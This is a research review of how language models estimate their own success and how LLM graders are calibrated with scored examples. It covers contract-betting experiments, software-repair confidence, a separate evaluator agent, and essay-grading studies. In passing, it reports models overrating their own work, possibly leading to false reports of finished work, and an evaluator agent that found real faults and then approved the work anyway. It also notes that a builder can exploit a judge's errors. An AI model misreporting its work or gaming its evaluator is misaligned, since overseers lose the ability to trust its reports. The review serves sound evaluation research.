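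With this design, exactly half of the contracts are solvable at every position, whatever came before. A model that accepts or declines every contract makes nothing on average, while a perfect judge would make $0.50 per contract. A model that learned only how often it fails should end up with an average estimate of 50%.

The selection also removed 676 problems on which the models had disagreed. The remaining problems were easy for all the models or hard for all of them, so a model could do well just by recognising hard problems, like the judge in Xia and colleagues' simulation. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of whether a model can identify its own particular weaknesses.

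### More profit from fewer contracts

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 responded very differently to the same sequences:

| Measure | Perfect judge | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of success | 50% | Hardly changed, far too high | Fell somewhat, still far too high |
| Contracts accepted | 50% | Hardly changed | Fell to about 50% by the fifth contract |
| Average profit per contract | $0.50 | Stayed near zero | Rose |
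| AUROC | 1 | Rose slightly | Did not rise |

The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also lowered their estimates and earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. More capable models generally learned better from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model's average estimate was still above 50% at the end. AUROC improved a little for most models but fell for several of the smaller ones.

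Profit can rise without any improvement in AUROC because it also depends on where a model sets its threshold. Let a₁ be the share of solvable contracts that the model accepts and a₀ the share of unsolvable ones. Since half the contracts are of each kind, the average profit per contract is

$$E[\text{profit}] = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 - a_0)$$

A hypothetical model with a sensitivity of 1 has an AUROC of 0.76. With a lenient threshold, it might accept 98% of the solvable contracts and 84% of the unsolvable ones, for a profit of about 7 cents per contract. If it raises the threshold until it accepts half of all contracts, it accepts 69% of the solvable ones and 31% of the unsolvable ones, and its profit nearly triples to 19 cents per contract with no change in AUROC.

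This is roughly what the successful models did. Barkan and colleagues attribute most of the extra profit to the models accepting fewer contracts rather than choosing better ones. The gain is real for a developer, since an agent that attempts fewer hopeless tasks wastes less money. But anyone who looked only at profit could easily conclude that the model had learned to recognise its failures.

### Reasonable decisions from inflated estimates

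A model might estimate a high chance of success and then ignore that estimate when deciding whether to accept a contract. Barkan and colleagues therefore tested whether each model accepted a contract whenever its estimate was above some threshold. They let the threshold vary with the model's profit so far, because a player who has lost money may take different risks from one who is ahead. This rule matched nearly all of each model's decisions.

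The thresholds also indicate how a model weighs losses against gains. Economists describe this with a utility function u(w), which measures how much a player values having w dollars. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive:

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Rearranging gives

$$\frac{u(w)-u(w-1)}{u(w+1)-u(w)} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The left side compares the value of the dollar at risk with the value of the dollar on offer. A model that accepts a contract only when its estimated chance of success is above 80% gives losing a dollar four times the weight of gaining one. A player who cared only about average profit would accept any contract with a chance above 50%. All the models were risk-averse, meaning that their thresholds for accepting were above 50%.

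Risk aversion explains how a small drop in confidence could cause a large drop in acceptance. Suppose a model accepts only contracts it estimates it has an above 80% chance of completing, and it gives ten contracts estimates of 95%, 92%, 90%, 88%, 87%, 86%, 85%, 84%, 82% and 75%. It accepts nine. If a few failures lower every estimate by six points, the average is still about 80%, but the model accepts only five, because four of the original estimates were within six points of the threshold.

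Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided more or less rationally and lost money because their estimates were too high. The evidence for rationality is weaker than it sounds. They note that every utility function rises with wealth, as a rational player's should, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 1. The consistency of the thresholds is real evidence, but a model that accepts almost everything can achieve it easily, because a very low threshold would fit its decisions well. The model also wrote its estimate and its decision on the same line, which probably made the two more likely to agree.

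The risk aversion may not be the model's own preference. The prompt included an instruction to decline any contract on which the model was not confident of success, which is a stricter rule than maximising profit requires.

An earlier version of the paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, attributed the higher earnings to increasing risk aversion, meaning that the models raised their thresholds as they gained experience. The later version puts more weight on falling estimates. Its analysis groups contracts by profit rather than by position in the sequence, so it can't fully separate the two explanations. But most models were less risk-averse once they had lost more than $2, which is some evidence that failure didn't raise their thresholds.

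### Differences from self-evaluation against examples

The contracts give a model its own past work with reliable labels, which is close to a set of labelled good and bad examples. But the model uses this record to judge a task it has not yet attempted. It has no code to inspect, so it could not look for a bug that an earlier failure had taught it to check for. It could only notice that the new task resembled one it had failed. AUROC might improve more if the model judged finished code.

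The labels also arrive one at a time. A model has none for its first estimate and at most eight for its last. It gets no label for a contract it declines, so if it becomes too cautious, the labels won't show which of the declined tasks it could have solved. Its record can also become misleadingly good. The imaginary model with the stricter threshold would succeed on 69% of the contracts it accepted, although only half of all contracts were solvable. Someone who prepares a fixed set of examples can avoid this by choosing the mix of good and bad work.

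When the code failed, the model learned only that at least one test had failed. It had to work out the fault for itself, whereas a good exemplar would explain it. The researchers also switched off hidden reasoning, the private working that many current models do before they reply. Otherwise, a model could have solved the problem before giving an estimate that was meant to come first. This was necessary for the experiment, but it limits how far the results apply to models as people now use them. In the tests of Rehearse, the record affected AUROC differently for reasoning models than for other models.

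It is also unclear how much of the new caution came from the outcomes. In the prompt, Barkan and colleagues told models to remember their failures, described a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence and asked them to be more judicious. They did not run the same sequences without outcomes or with false ones. The instruction was present from the first contract, so it alone cannot explain the change, but it may have strengthened the effect of each failure.

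The results only partly support the idea that models learn from examples how often they fail. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, including five random patients as examples brought predicted deaths almost exactly to the true rate. In the coding experiment, every model's average estimate stayed above the true rate of 50% even with up to eight earlier outcomes in view, and GPT-4.1's estimate barely changed. Models may adjust more to evidence about patients than to evidence about themselves, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

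### Growing confidence on long tasks

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. A model could run up to 70 commands per task. It estimated its chance of succeeding at the task after each command and again after submitting its repair. The prompt stressed that the model was being tested on its estimates, not its repairs.

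All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Reasoning models, which could use hidden reasoning this time, did no better than the others.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they would fail. Several of them separated successes from failures much better when they looked back at the submitted repair. This final estimate is the closest of the paper's measurements to self-evaluation, and it suggests that a model should judge its work in a separate step after finishing it. Without that step, the gradual rise in confidence may contribute to false reports of finished work.

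### Drawings without feedback

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people and chatbots on a game like Pictionary in which nobody learned their results. Participants tried to identify 20 quick hand-drawn sketches, and estimated before and after the game how many they would get or had got right. The study included 164 people, as well as ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, each run 30 times in May and June 2024.

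| | Right answers out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | 0.74 |

Gemini identified fewer than one sketch in 20 and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14. ChatGPT-4 performed about as well as people and began with a realistic estimate, but it too became more overconfident. People's estimates became slightly more accurate. ChatGPT-4's final estimate in this game was higher than Gemini's, although the summary in Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It* describes Gemini as the worst performer that believed it did best.

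Gemini's AUROC was close to the other models', so it usually gave its right guesses more confidence than its wrong ones. That AUROC is imprecise because only about 28 of Gemini's 600 guesses were right. Still, Gemini is an extreme case of fair discrimination with very poor calibration, and telling the model its true success rate would have corrected most of the error.

Gemini may already have had some of that information. Before the first estimate, every participant guessed five practice sketches and learned the right answers. If Gemini did as badly in practice as in the main game, it would have got all five wrong in about four runs out of five. It still predicted it would get half of the next 20 right. So five labelled failures might have had little effect, although Cash and colleagues did not test what it would have predicted without them.

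The later rise, from 10.03 to 14.40, came after 20 guesses with no feedback. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' suggestion that models treat their own answers as evidence of success. Danny Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, suggested in the Neuroscience News article that a chatbot might judge itself better after thousands or millions of trials, which is closer to training than to a few-shot prompt.

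### Newer models that underestimate themselves

Current models are much stronger than those in either study, and some now underrate their general ability. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 5 December 2026) reports a quick test in which models estimated their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller one, gave similar estimates.

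Variengien then gave models access to the web and let them write and run code to test their own abilities, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came when a model worked out how recent its training data was and inferred that it was newer than it had assumed. Variengien suggests that models' views of themselves come more from text about earlier models than from their own behaviour.

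If so, a model that assumes it performs like a typical older system could overrate itself when it is weaker than that system and underrate itself when it is stronger. This is only a guess. A model could also underrate its general ability relative to other models and still approve its own faulty program.

Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found that models also underestimate their knowledge on specific questions. Nie tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and central bank decisions, and asked whether they knew each answer or were guessing. After controls for easy guesses, GPT-5 was right on 76% of the remaining facts but claimed to know only 38%. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know, compared with about 27% expected by chance.

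If these figures all describe the same facts, GPT-5 must have been right about nearly everything it claimed to know. Its claims would then be informative but far too cautious, unlike those of Gemma, which readily approved its own trivia answers. Labelled failures would probably not help GPT-5, as with the underconfident DeepSeek Flash. When Nie told models to answer as of an earlier date, most of their claims to know the answers disappeared but their accuracy stayed the same, so a prompt can evidently change these claims without changing what a model knows.

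## A separate evaluator tuned with scored examples

A developer who does not trust a model to judge its own work can give that job to a second agent. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic that did this because Claude tended to praise its own mediocre web designs. One Claude agent built pages and applications, and another graded them, using scored examples in its prompt for the design work. The grader became useful after several rounds of correction, but the post does not report how much it overrated the work before or after. Studies that feed a grader's past mistakes back into its prompt report some measurements of this kind.

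### Grading web designs

Whether a design is beautiful is hard to judge consistently, so Rajasekaran broke the question into four criteria:

| Criterion | What the evaluator looks for |
|---|---|
| Design quality | Colours, type, layout and images that form a coherent whole with its own mood |
| Originality | Deliberate choices instead of templates, default components and typical AI patterns, such as purple gradients over white cards |
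| Craft | Sound spacing, contrast, colour harmony and type hierarchy |
| Functionality | Whether users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing |

Claude did well on craft and functionality without help, so design quality and originality carried more weight. Both agents received the criteria, and the evaluator also received few-shot examples with detailed score breakdowns. An example could show a page that deserved high marks for craft but low ones for originality. Rajasekaran credits the examples with aligning the grades to the engineer's preferences and reducing score drift from one round to the next.

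Anthropic's post does not include the examples or their number. AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), a write-up of a talk by two of Rajasekaran's colleagues, describes using strong designs alongside generic AI-made ones, which would make the examples contrastive.

In each round, the evaluator opened the page through Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser. It moved around the page, took screenshots, scored each criterion and wrote a critique. The builder then refined the design or dropped it for a new one. A run took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours. In one run, for a fictional Dutch art museum's website, the builder had a polished but predictable dark page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it replaced the page with a 3D gallery whose rooms visitors entered through doorways.

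Scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The post does not give the evaluator's scores for those versions, so it is unclear whether the evaluator agreed. Rising scores are weak evidence of rising quality, because the builder revises its work in response to the same evaluator that scores it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) warns that a system running thousands of iterations will find the cases where its judge is wrong and exploit them. A builder has far fewer chances to do so in fifteen rounds.

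### An evaluator that excused the faults it found

For complete applications, Rajasekaran added a planner that expanded a short request into a full specification. The builder worked through the specification one feature at a time, and agreed with the evaluator on how to test each feature before writing any code for it. The level editor of one game-making application had 27 test criteria. The evaluator then used the running application as a person would, and failed the work if it scored below a fixed threshold on any of four broad criteria.

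At first the evaluator found real faults but then decided they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Approving work despite a known fault is mainly a threshold problem, because the evaluator already has the evidence. Superficial testing reduces sensitivity, since the evaluator never encounters the fault.

Rajasekaran looked through the evaluator's logs, disagreed with some of its judgements, and changed the prompt to address them. After several rounds of this, the evaluator graded reasonably, but it still missed small layout faults, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features. The post does not specify whether the prompt included the misjudged cases themselves or only instructions based on them.

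Correcting an evaluator's particular misjudgements seems safer than telling it to be strict in general. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested language models on a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken. The best set-up differed from the human marks by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, while two human graders differed from each other by 2.61. But a short instruction to be a strict grader raised the error to 8 points or more for 14 of 17 open-weight models, and three of them stopped grading altogether. The extra error came from two sentences about withholding credit, such as "never give partial credit", rather than from the harsh tone.

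### How much the examples contributed

The most direct comparison in Anthropic's post is between two attempts to build a game maker from the same one-sentence request. A single agent's application looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The three agents' version had some flaws, including a wall that the player could not jump over, but its games worked. It took about six hours and $200, according to AI Engineer, and cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's version, according to the post.

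The two attempts differed in too many ways to credit the evaluator alone. The planner had turned the request into 16 features, and the three agents had far more time and computation. Each setup was also tried only once. Rajasekaran later removed parts of the system one at a time and judged that the planner and evaluator both still helped, but reported no trial without the scored examples.

The criteria probably account for some of the improvement in the web designs. Even the first version of a page, made before the evaluator gave any feedback, was noticeably better than a page made without the criteria. The wording of the criteria also affected the style, and a phrase about "museum quality" made the designs resemble one another.

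Lail and Markham tested criteria separately from scored examples. Adding one sentence about what to look for in each category of question raised the judge's accuracy by 3 points, more than any of their examples did. When they averaged eight scores per answer, the sentence still added 2.1 points, to reach 83.6%. Combining it with a bad example gave 82.6%, so the example did not help. However, the model had scored these examples itself, whereas an engineer with firm views on design can supply information that the model lacks.

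The browser may have mattered as much as either. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that what a judge could see made more difference than which of three judges was used. When the judge could not see the material that an answer had to respect, revising on its feedback left answers worse than the originals, both in following instructions and in answering questions. In following instructions, the loss grew with every round. An evaluator that had read only the game maker's code might have similarly misled the builder.

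### Why a separate evaluator may be easier to correct

Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work. This fits the evidence that models trust an answer more when it is presented as their own. A separate evaluator also starts without the builder's reasons for thinking the work is finished. AI Engineer reports that the team tried showing the evaluator the builder's reasoning but preferred to give it only a structured summary, because the reasoning could also pass on the builder's mistaken confidence.

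But the post gives no figures to support this claim, such as how many prompts the engineer tried for each role. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* is more pessimistic about tuning. It concludes that developers cannot reliably make a judge less biased by asking it to be, and recommends treating the judge's verdict as advice rather than the final decision. A developer could follow this advice and still use Rajasekaran's loop, as long as a person or a software test decides what to accept.

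The project also suggests when a separate evaluator is worth its cost. Rajasekaran later switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to the stronger Opus 4.6, which could build for over two hours without dividing the work into separate features. The evaluator therefore checked the application at the end of a build instead of after each feature. It became an unnecessary expense on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that users could not drag audio clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

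This finding does not show that Opus 4.6 judged its own work better, because a builder that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking even if it overrates its remaining failures as much as before.

### ALLURE's record of misjudged answers

In *ALLURE*, Hasanbeig, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had already developed a systematic way to correct an evaluator, GPT-4. It marked answers by eight language models, including GPT-4 itself, to planning puzzles such as finding a route through connected rooms. A simple program compared each answer with the correct one and flagged cases where GPT-4's mark of 1 or 0 looked wrong. The researchers turned these cases into examples with the correct mark, and a person checked them before they were stored. When GPT-4 marked further answers to the same kind of puzzle, its prompt included stored examples.

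One stored example came from a map where moving left from room 3 led to room 6. The expected answer was "3, 6", and the example showed that "3, Left, 6" was also correct. GPT-4 had wrongly rejected "1, Left, 2" on another puzzle, but accepted it after seeing the example. The method can therefore correct an evaluator that is too strict as well as one that is too lenient.

The researchers tested the method on 504 answers. Performance fell as they added up to 30 randomly chosen examples, then rose above its starting level at 45. They also sorted the examples by what had misled GPT-4 and removed one type at a time:

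| Examples in the prompt | Marking errors |
|---|---|
| All | 19 |
| All except answers that misled GPT-4 with keywords from the task | 62 |
| All except answers that misled it with long arguments | 23 |

The large difference suggests that GPT-4 learned from the examples how to deal with particular faults. If they had only made it stricter, it should have mattered little which type was missing. But Hasanbeig and colleagues do not report how many examples of each type there were, and the keyword group may have been the largest. They also do not describe a separate test set, so some of the stored mistakes may have been among the 504 answers.

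With all the examples, the area under the curve (AUROC) was 0.96. This is less informative about discrimination than usual, because GPT-4 gave only marks of 1 or 0. For a judge with two possible marks,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{a_1+(1-a_0)}{2}$$

where a₁ is the share of right answers that it accepts and a₀ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A change of threshold can raise this figure without any gain in sensitivity. The imaginary judge with a sensitivity of 2 would go from 0.58 to 0.84 just by raising its threshold from −1 to 1.

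In a second experiment, GPT-4 judged whether news summaries by four older models were factually correct. Its agreement with human ratings improved for all four models' summaries when the prompt included at least four examples. Comparing a summary with an article is closer to ordinary grading than checking an answer against a key.

### Consistency from many examples

*Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to Rajasekaran's claim that examples reduced score drift. GPT-4o rated another model's solutions to GSM8K problems from 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of the ratings changed when it rated the same solutions again. Adding examples with ratings and reasons made the two sets of ratings agree more often, and agreement kept improving up to about 128 examples. Extra solutions without ratings made almost no difference.

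However, the example ratings came from GPT-4o itself. The researchers argue that consistent ratings may be enough, since perfect accuracy is hard to reach, but an evaluator that gave every solution an 8 would be perfectly consistent without telling good solutions from bad. They tested quality by having GPT-4o compare explanations it had written with and without examples. It preferred those written with examples, even after they swapped the order to cancel its preference for one position. They did not report whether correct solutions received higher ratings than wrong ones, which they could have checked using GSM8K's answer key.

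Examples scored by the model itself can also preserve its bias. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes this risk in agents that store their past work with their own grades and reuse it. Reusing this work helps when work that looks right usually is right, but is risky otherwise. Rajasekaran and the ALLURE researchers avoided this by comparing the evaluator's judgements with a person's or with an answer key.

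### Newer systems that learn from misgraded work

Databricks' *MemAlign* extracts general rules from experts' comments correcting a judge, and stores individual cases, especially ones the judge got wrong. When the judge evaluates new work, its prompt contains all the rules and the most similar past cases. In tests on several kinds of judgement, the judge improved after 2 to 10 corrections. With five or fewer, experts' comments helped slightly more than labels alone, which supports giving a reason with each example.

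Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, applied the method to judges of data analysis notebooks written by Databricks' own coding agent. Experts and judges rated up to nine aspects of 50 notebooks from 1 to 3. The researchers found the judges too polite. They used corrections from three quarters of the notebooks at a time and tested the judges on the rest. These are some of the average differences between a judge's score and the experts':

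| Aspect | Before | Rules and past cases | Rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 0.680 | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Model use | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.268 |
| Handling of missing data | 0.474 | 0.053 | No improvement |
| Experiment logging | 0.062 | No significant change | 0.396 |

The past cases clearly added information that the rules had lost. Nosov and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they doubted that 50 notebooks would contain cases similar enough to help. The result also differs from Lail and Markham's, possibly because these examples included experts' scores and were chosen for their similarity to the new work.

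The samples were small. The figures for missing data would be consistent with a sample of just 19 notebooks in which the total error fell from nine points to one. To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers also seem to have drawn samples of 100 from their 50 notebooks, which would make the intervals about 30% too narrow. On data exploration, where the experts disagreed most with one another, the judge's error rose by 0.13, though this could be chance.

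These errors do not distinguish leniency from a poor ability to tell good notebooks from bad ones. If the experts gave nearly every notebook a 2, a judge could achieve a very low error by always giving a 2. Nosov and colleagues do not report how the experts' scores were distributed.

Cohen's kappa guards against this, because it measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

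Here p_o is the share of cases in which two graders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. A grader that gives everything the same mark has a kappa of zero. *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues, 2026) reports kappa for CARO, a method that automates much of Rajasekaran's loop. CARO sorts a grader's mistakes by type, such as answers that deserved 0 but received 1. A language model is then given each type of mistake, along with borderline answers that the grader marked correctly, and writes a rule to prevent that mistake.

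In one case, teachers had to analyse a student's mathematical reasoning. GPT-4o-mini was giving a mark to vague remarks that the student had "some understanding". The new rule required specific evidence from the student's work. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human marks before and after CARO:

| Answers graded | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
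| Average of three datasets | 51% | 78% | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Physics, criterion 3 | 82% | 95% | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Physics, criterion 9 | 15% | 90% | −0.04 | −0.02 |

On criterion 3 of the physics task, the grader became much better at telling which answers met the standard. On criterion 9, accuracy rose by 75 percentage points while kappa stayed near zero, because the grader had learned to give the common mark without learning which answers deserved it. Average kappa more than doubled, so corrections can improve a grader's ability to tell good answers from bad, at least when a model is grading people's answers. In 93% of runs, the best prompt came from a rule aimed at one type of mistake rather than a version that combined several, which favours fixing mistakes one type at a time.

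GUIDE, a related method designed by Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), puts the examples themselves in the prompt. It favours pairs of similar answers that deserve adjacent marks. For each answer, a language model explains why it deserves its mark and not the one above or below. Their paper, *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, reports better grading than with examples chosen only for their similarity to the new answer, especially on borderline cases. An evaluator of web designs could use the same kind of pair, such as two polished pages, only one of which shows original choices.

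## Marked essays as reference points for the grader

Much of the best evidence on scored examples comes from models that grade work by students or by other models. People have already marked this work, so researchers can check whether examples bring a grader's average closer to the human average and whether they help it rank the work correctly. This evidence applies only indirectly to overrating, because the models were not judging their own work and many graded more harshly than people did before they saw examples.

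### Physics essays at Durham University

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark 55 scripts from an undergraduate physics course. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words on subjects such as interpretations of quantum mechanics, and five people had marked every script. The models marked the essays with no help, then with the guidance the human markers had used, and then with the guidance and five exemplars. The exemplars came from five other scripts, which ranged from near the bottom to near the top of the human marks, and each carried its average human mark.

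| Marker | Average mark out of 100 | Standard deviation | Average error | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, no help | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 (−0.17 to 0.34) |
| Models, guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 (−0.29 to 0.21) |
| Models, guidance and exemplars | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 (−0.22 to 0.28) |
| People | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.05 (−0.21 to 0.31) |

For the models, the last two columns compare the average of the five models' marks with the average human mark, while for people they compare one marker with another.

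The exemplars cut the average error by three quarters, and every model improved. The models' errors ranged from 9.6 to 25.1 marks without help and from 3.0 to 5.9 with exemplars. The guidance alone did little, and raised Grok's error from 9.6 to 14.5. But no model's rank correlation reliably differed from zero in any condition.

An error of 3.2 marks is also less impressive than it looks, because the human averages for the exemplars ran only from 12.2 to 14.2 out of 20, or from 61 to 71 out of 100. If the other scripts had a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread, a marker who gave every script the same mark, the overall human average, would be wrong by only about 2.4 marks. The models could therefore get a low error by staying close to the marks in the prompt. We would expect them to do this if the exemplars only showed them how people use the scale.

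The example essays also offered little contrast. Neighbouring ones differed by 1 to 4 marks out of 100, while two people marking the same essay differed by almost 7 on average. If a model looked for what separated an essay marked 13.4 from one marked 13.6, the differences it found would mostly have been due to chance.

The human marks limit what anyone can conclude about ranking. Their reliability, the share of the variation in individual marks that reflects real differences between scripts, was 0.035, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.11. Averaging k markers raises a reliability of ρ to

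$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For five markers this gives about 0.15. A perfect judge could expect a correlation with the average mark of at most the square root of that, about 0.39. The interval for the models with exemplars reaches 0.28, so it rules out a perfect judge but not one that picked up a good part of what the markers had in common. The markers may also have had nothing in common.

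DeepSeek ranked the scripts consistently but differently from the human markers. When it marked them several times without exemplars, its rankings correlated with one another at 0.82 or more and with the human ranking at 0.15 or less. This study can't establish whether DeepSeek or the human markers ranked the scripts better.

AI systems wrote some of the essays. The human markers gave these almost the same average mark as the students' essays, but the models usually gave them lower marks. Exemplars raised the marks given by graders that were too harsh, so the study provides no direct evidence that they would lower the marks given by a lenient one.

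### Questions with a reference solution

The same models ranked answers well when the task had a definite solution. Yeadon and colleagues had them mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. The models were given no solution, the correct solution, or a false one with, for example, the wrong sign or a value ten times too large.

| Solution in the prompt | Average error, as a share of available marks | Rank correlation with human marks |
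|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 0.85 |
| Correct | 8.3% | 0.89 |
| False | 31.6% | 0.77 |

Giving the models correct solutions mainly reduced leniency. Without the solutions, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero, typically neat calculations with a wrong final number. With the solutions, this happened twice. However, the number of answers that deserved full marks but got zero from all five models rose from 9 to 12. These answers often involved estimates or different wording, and the solution may have led the models to require a closer match.

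False solutions distorted the marks much more than the ranking. On five questions worth several marks each, all the models gave zero to a fully correct answer because it disagreed with the false solution. More reasoning did not reliably prevent this. With a prompt to reason step by step, DeepSeek-V3.2's error with false solutions fell from 36.9% to 25.3%, but a DeepSeek model with built-in reasoning had an error of 39.1%.

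Unlike an exemplar, a reference solution answers the same question that the grader is marking. Still, graders that defer to a false solution will probably also defer to a wrong label on an exemplar.

### Copying scores from the examples

A language model produces a score like any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next, so a score that already appears in the prompt becomes more likely. *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case, in which Google's PaLM-2 rated translations from 0 to 100. Without examples, the model nearly always chose from a few numbers such as 50, 90 and 95, and never chose 79. After it was shown a single example with a score of 79, that score began to dominate its ratings.

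For each number of examples, the researchers tried 100 sets. Even when they drew the sets from across the range of scores, the examples almost never improved the correlation with human ratings.

Examples helped more when the model did not have to give a score. In a second method, PaLM-2 listed the errors in each translation, and a fixed rule subtracted roughly 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. Agreement with people improved as the researchers added examples, up to four. With the best set of examples, the larger PaLM-2 model's correlation with human ratings was 0.44 for Chinese to English, against 0.35 when it gave scores directly without examples. The examples had their errors marked but included no overall score for the model to copy.

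PaLM-2 is an old model, but later tests have found similar behaviour. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) used Llama models to score answers from a type of interview common in medical school admissions. With four or more examples, the scores drifted towards the last example's score. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that grades leaned towards those of the last texts in the prompt.

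Examples can also widen the spread of scores. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested three open models as graders of answers to medical questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Without examples, the models' scores had 32% of the spread of the human ones. Examples with human ratings raised this to 62%, and raised the average correlation with human scores from 0.08 to 0.12. The effect on spread may depend on how spread out the graders' scores were to begin with, since the Durham models' marks were more spread out than the human ones before the models saw exemplars. In both studies, the examples changed how the graders used the scale far more than how they ranked the work.

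### An earlier score for the same work

A grader may also see a score that the work received in an earlier round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a score with 20 texts by GPT-5.2, including summaries, stories and factual answers. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also presented the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The text was identical, and the researchers had chosen the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99.

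| Model | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 | +4.2 points |

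GPT-4.1 did more than copy the earlier score. It gave one story an average of 5.00 without the notice, 4.80 when the prompt described it only as a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. Earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had almost the same effect, so the model seems to have reacted to the story's earlier failure. On a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27.

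For that summary, with a warning to ignore the earlier score, the drop no longer depended on how high that score was. The overall drop remained, at 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. The warning worked better in a separate test in which GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. An earlier wrong label lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points without the warning and made no measurable difference with it.

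A judge can reasonably treat an earlier low score as evidence, but these scores contained no information about the text. When a model drafts, scores and revises its own work in a loop, leaving old scores in the prompt could lower its self-scores without making them better informed. The simplest precaution is to remove earlier scores before asking for a new one.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

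Labelled samples can also correct a grader without being included in its prompt. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested this as part of a pre-registered audit, whose main hypotheses and analyses were fixed before data collection. Twelve models marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 above it. Two graders with similar correlations could therefore differ by as much as 219 points on a typical essay.

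Sunkavalli concluded that 30 to 100 anchor essays, which are essays with known human marks, recover most of the error that can be recovered. The anchors went into a numerical correction. This test was exploratory, because Sunkavalli added it after registering the study. The simplest correction shifts every score by the same amount:

$$s'=s+(\bar h-\bar s)$$

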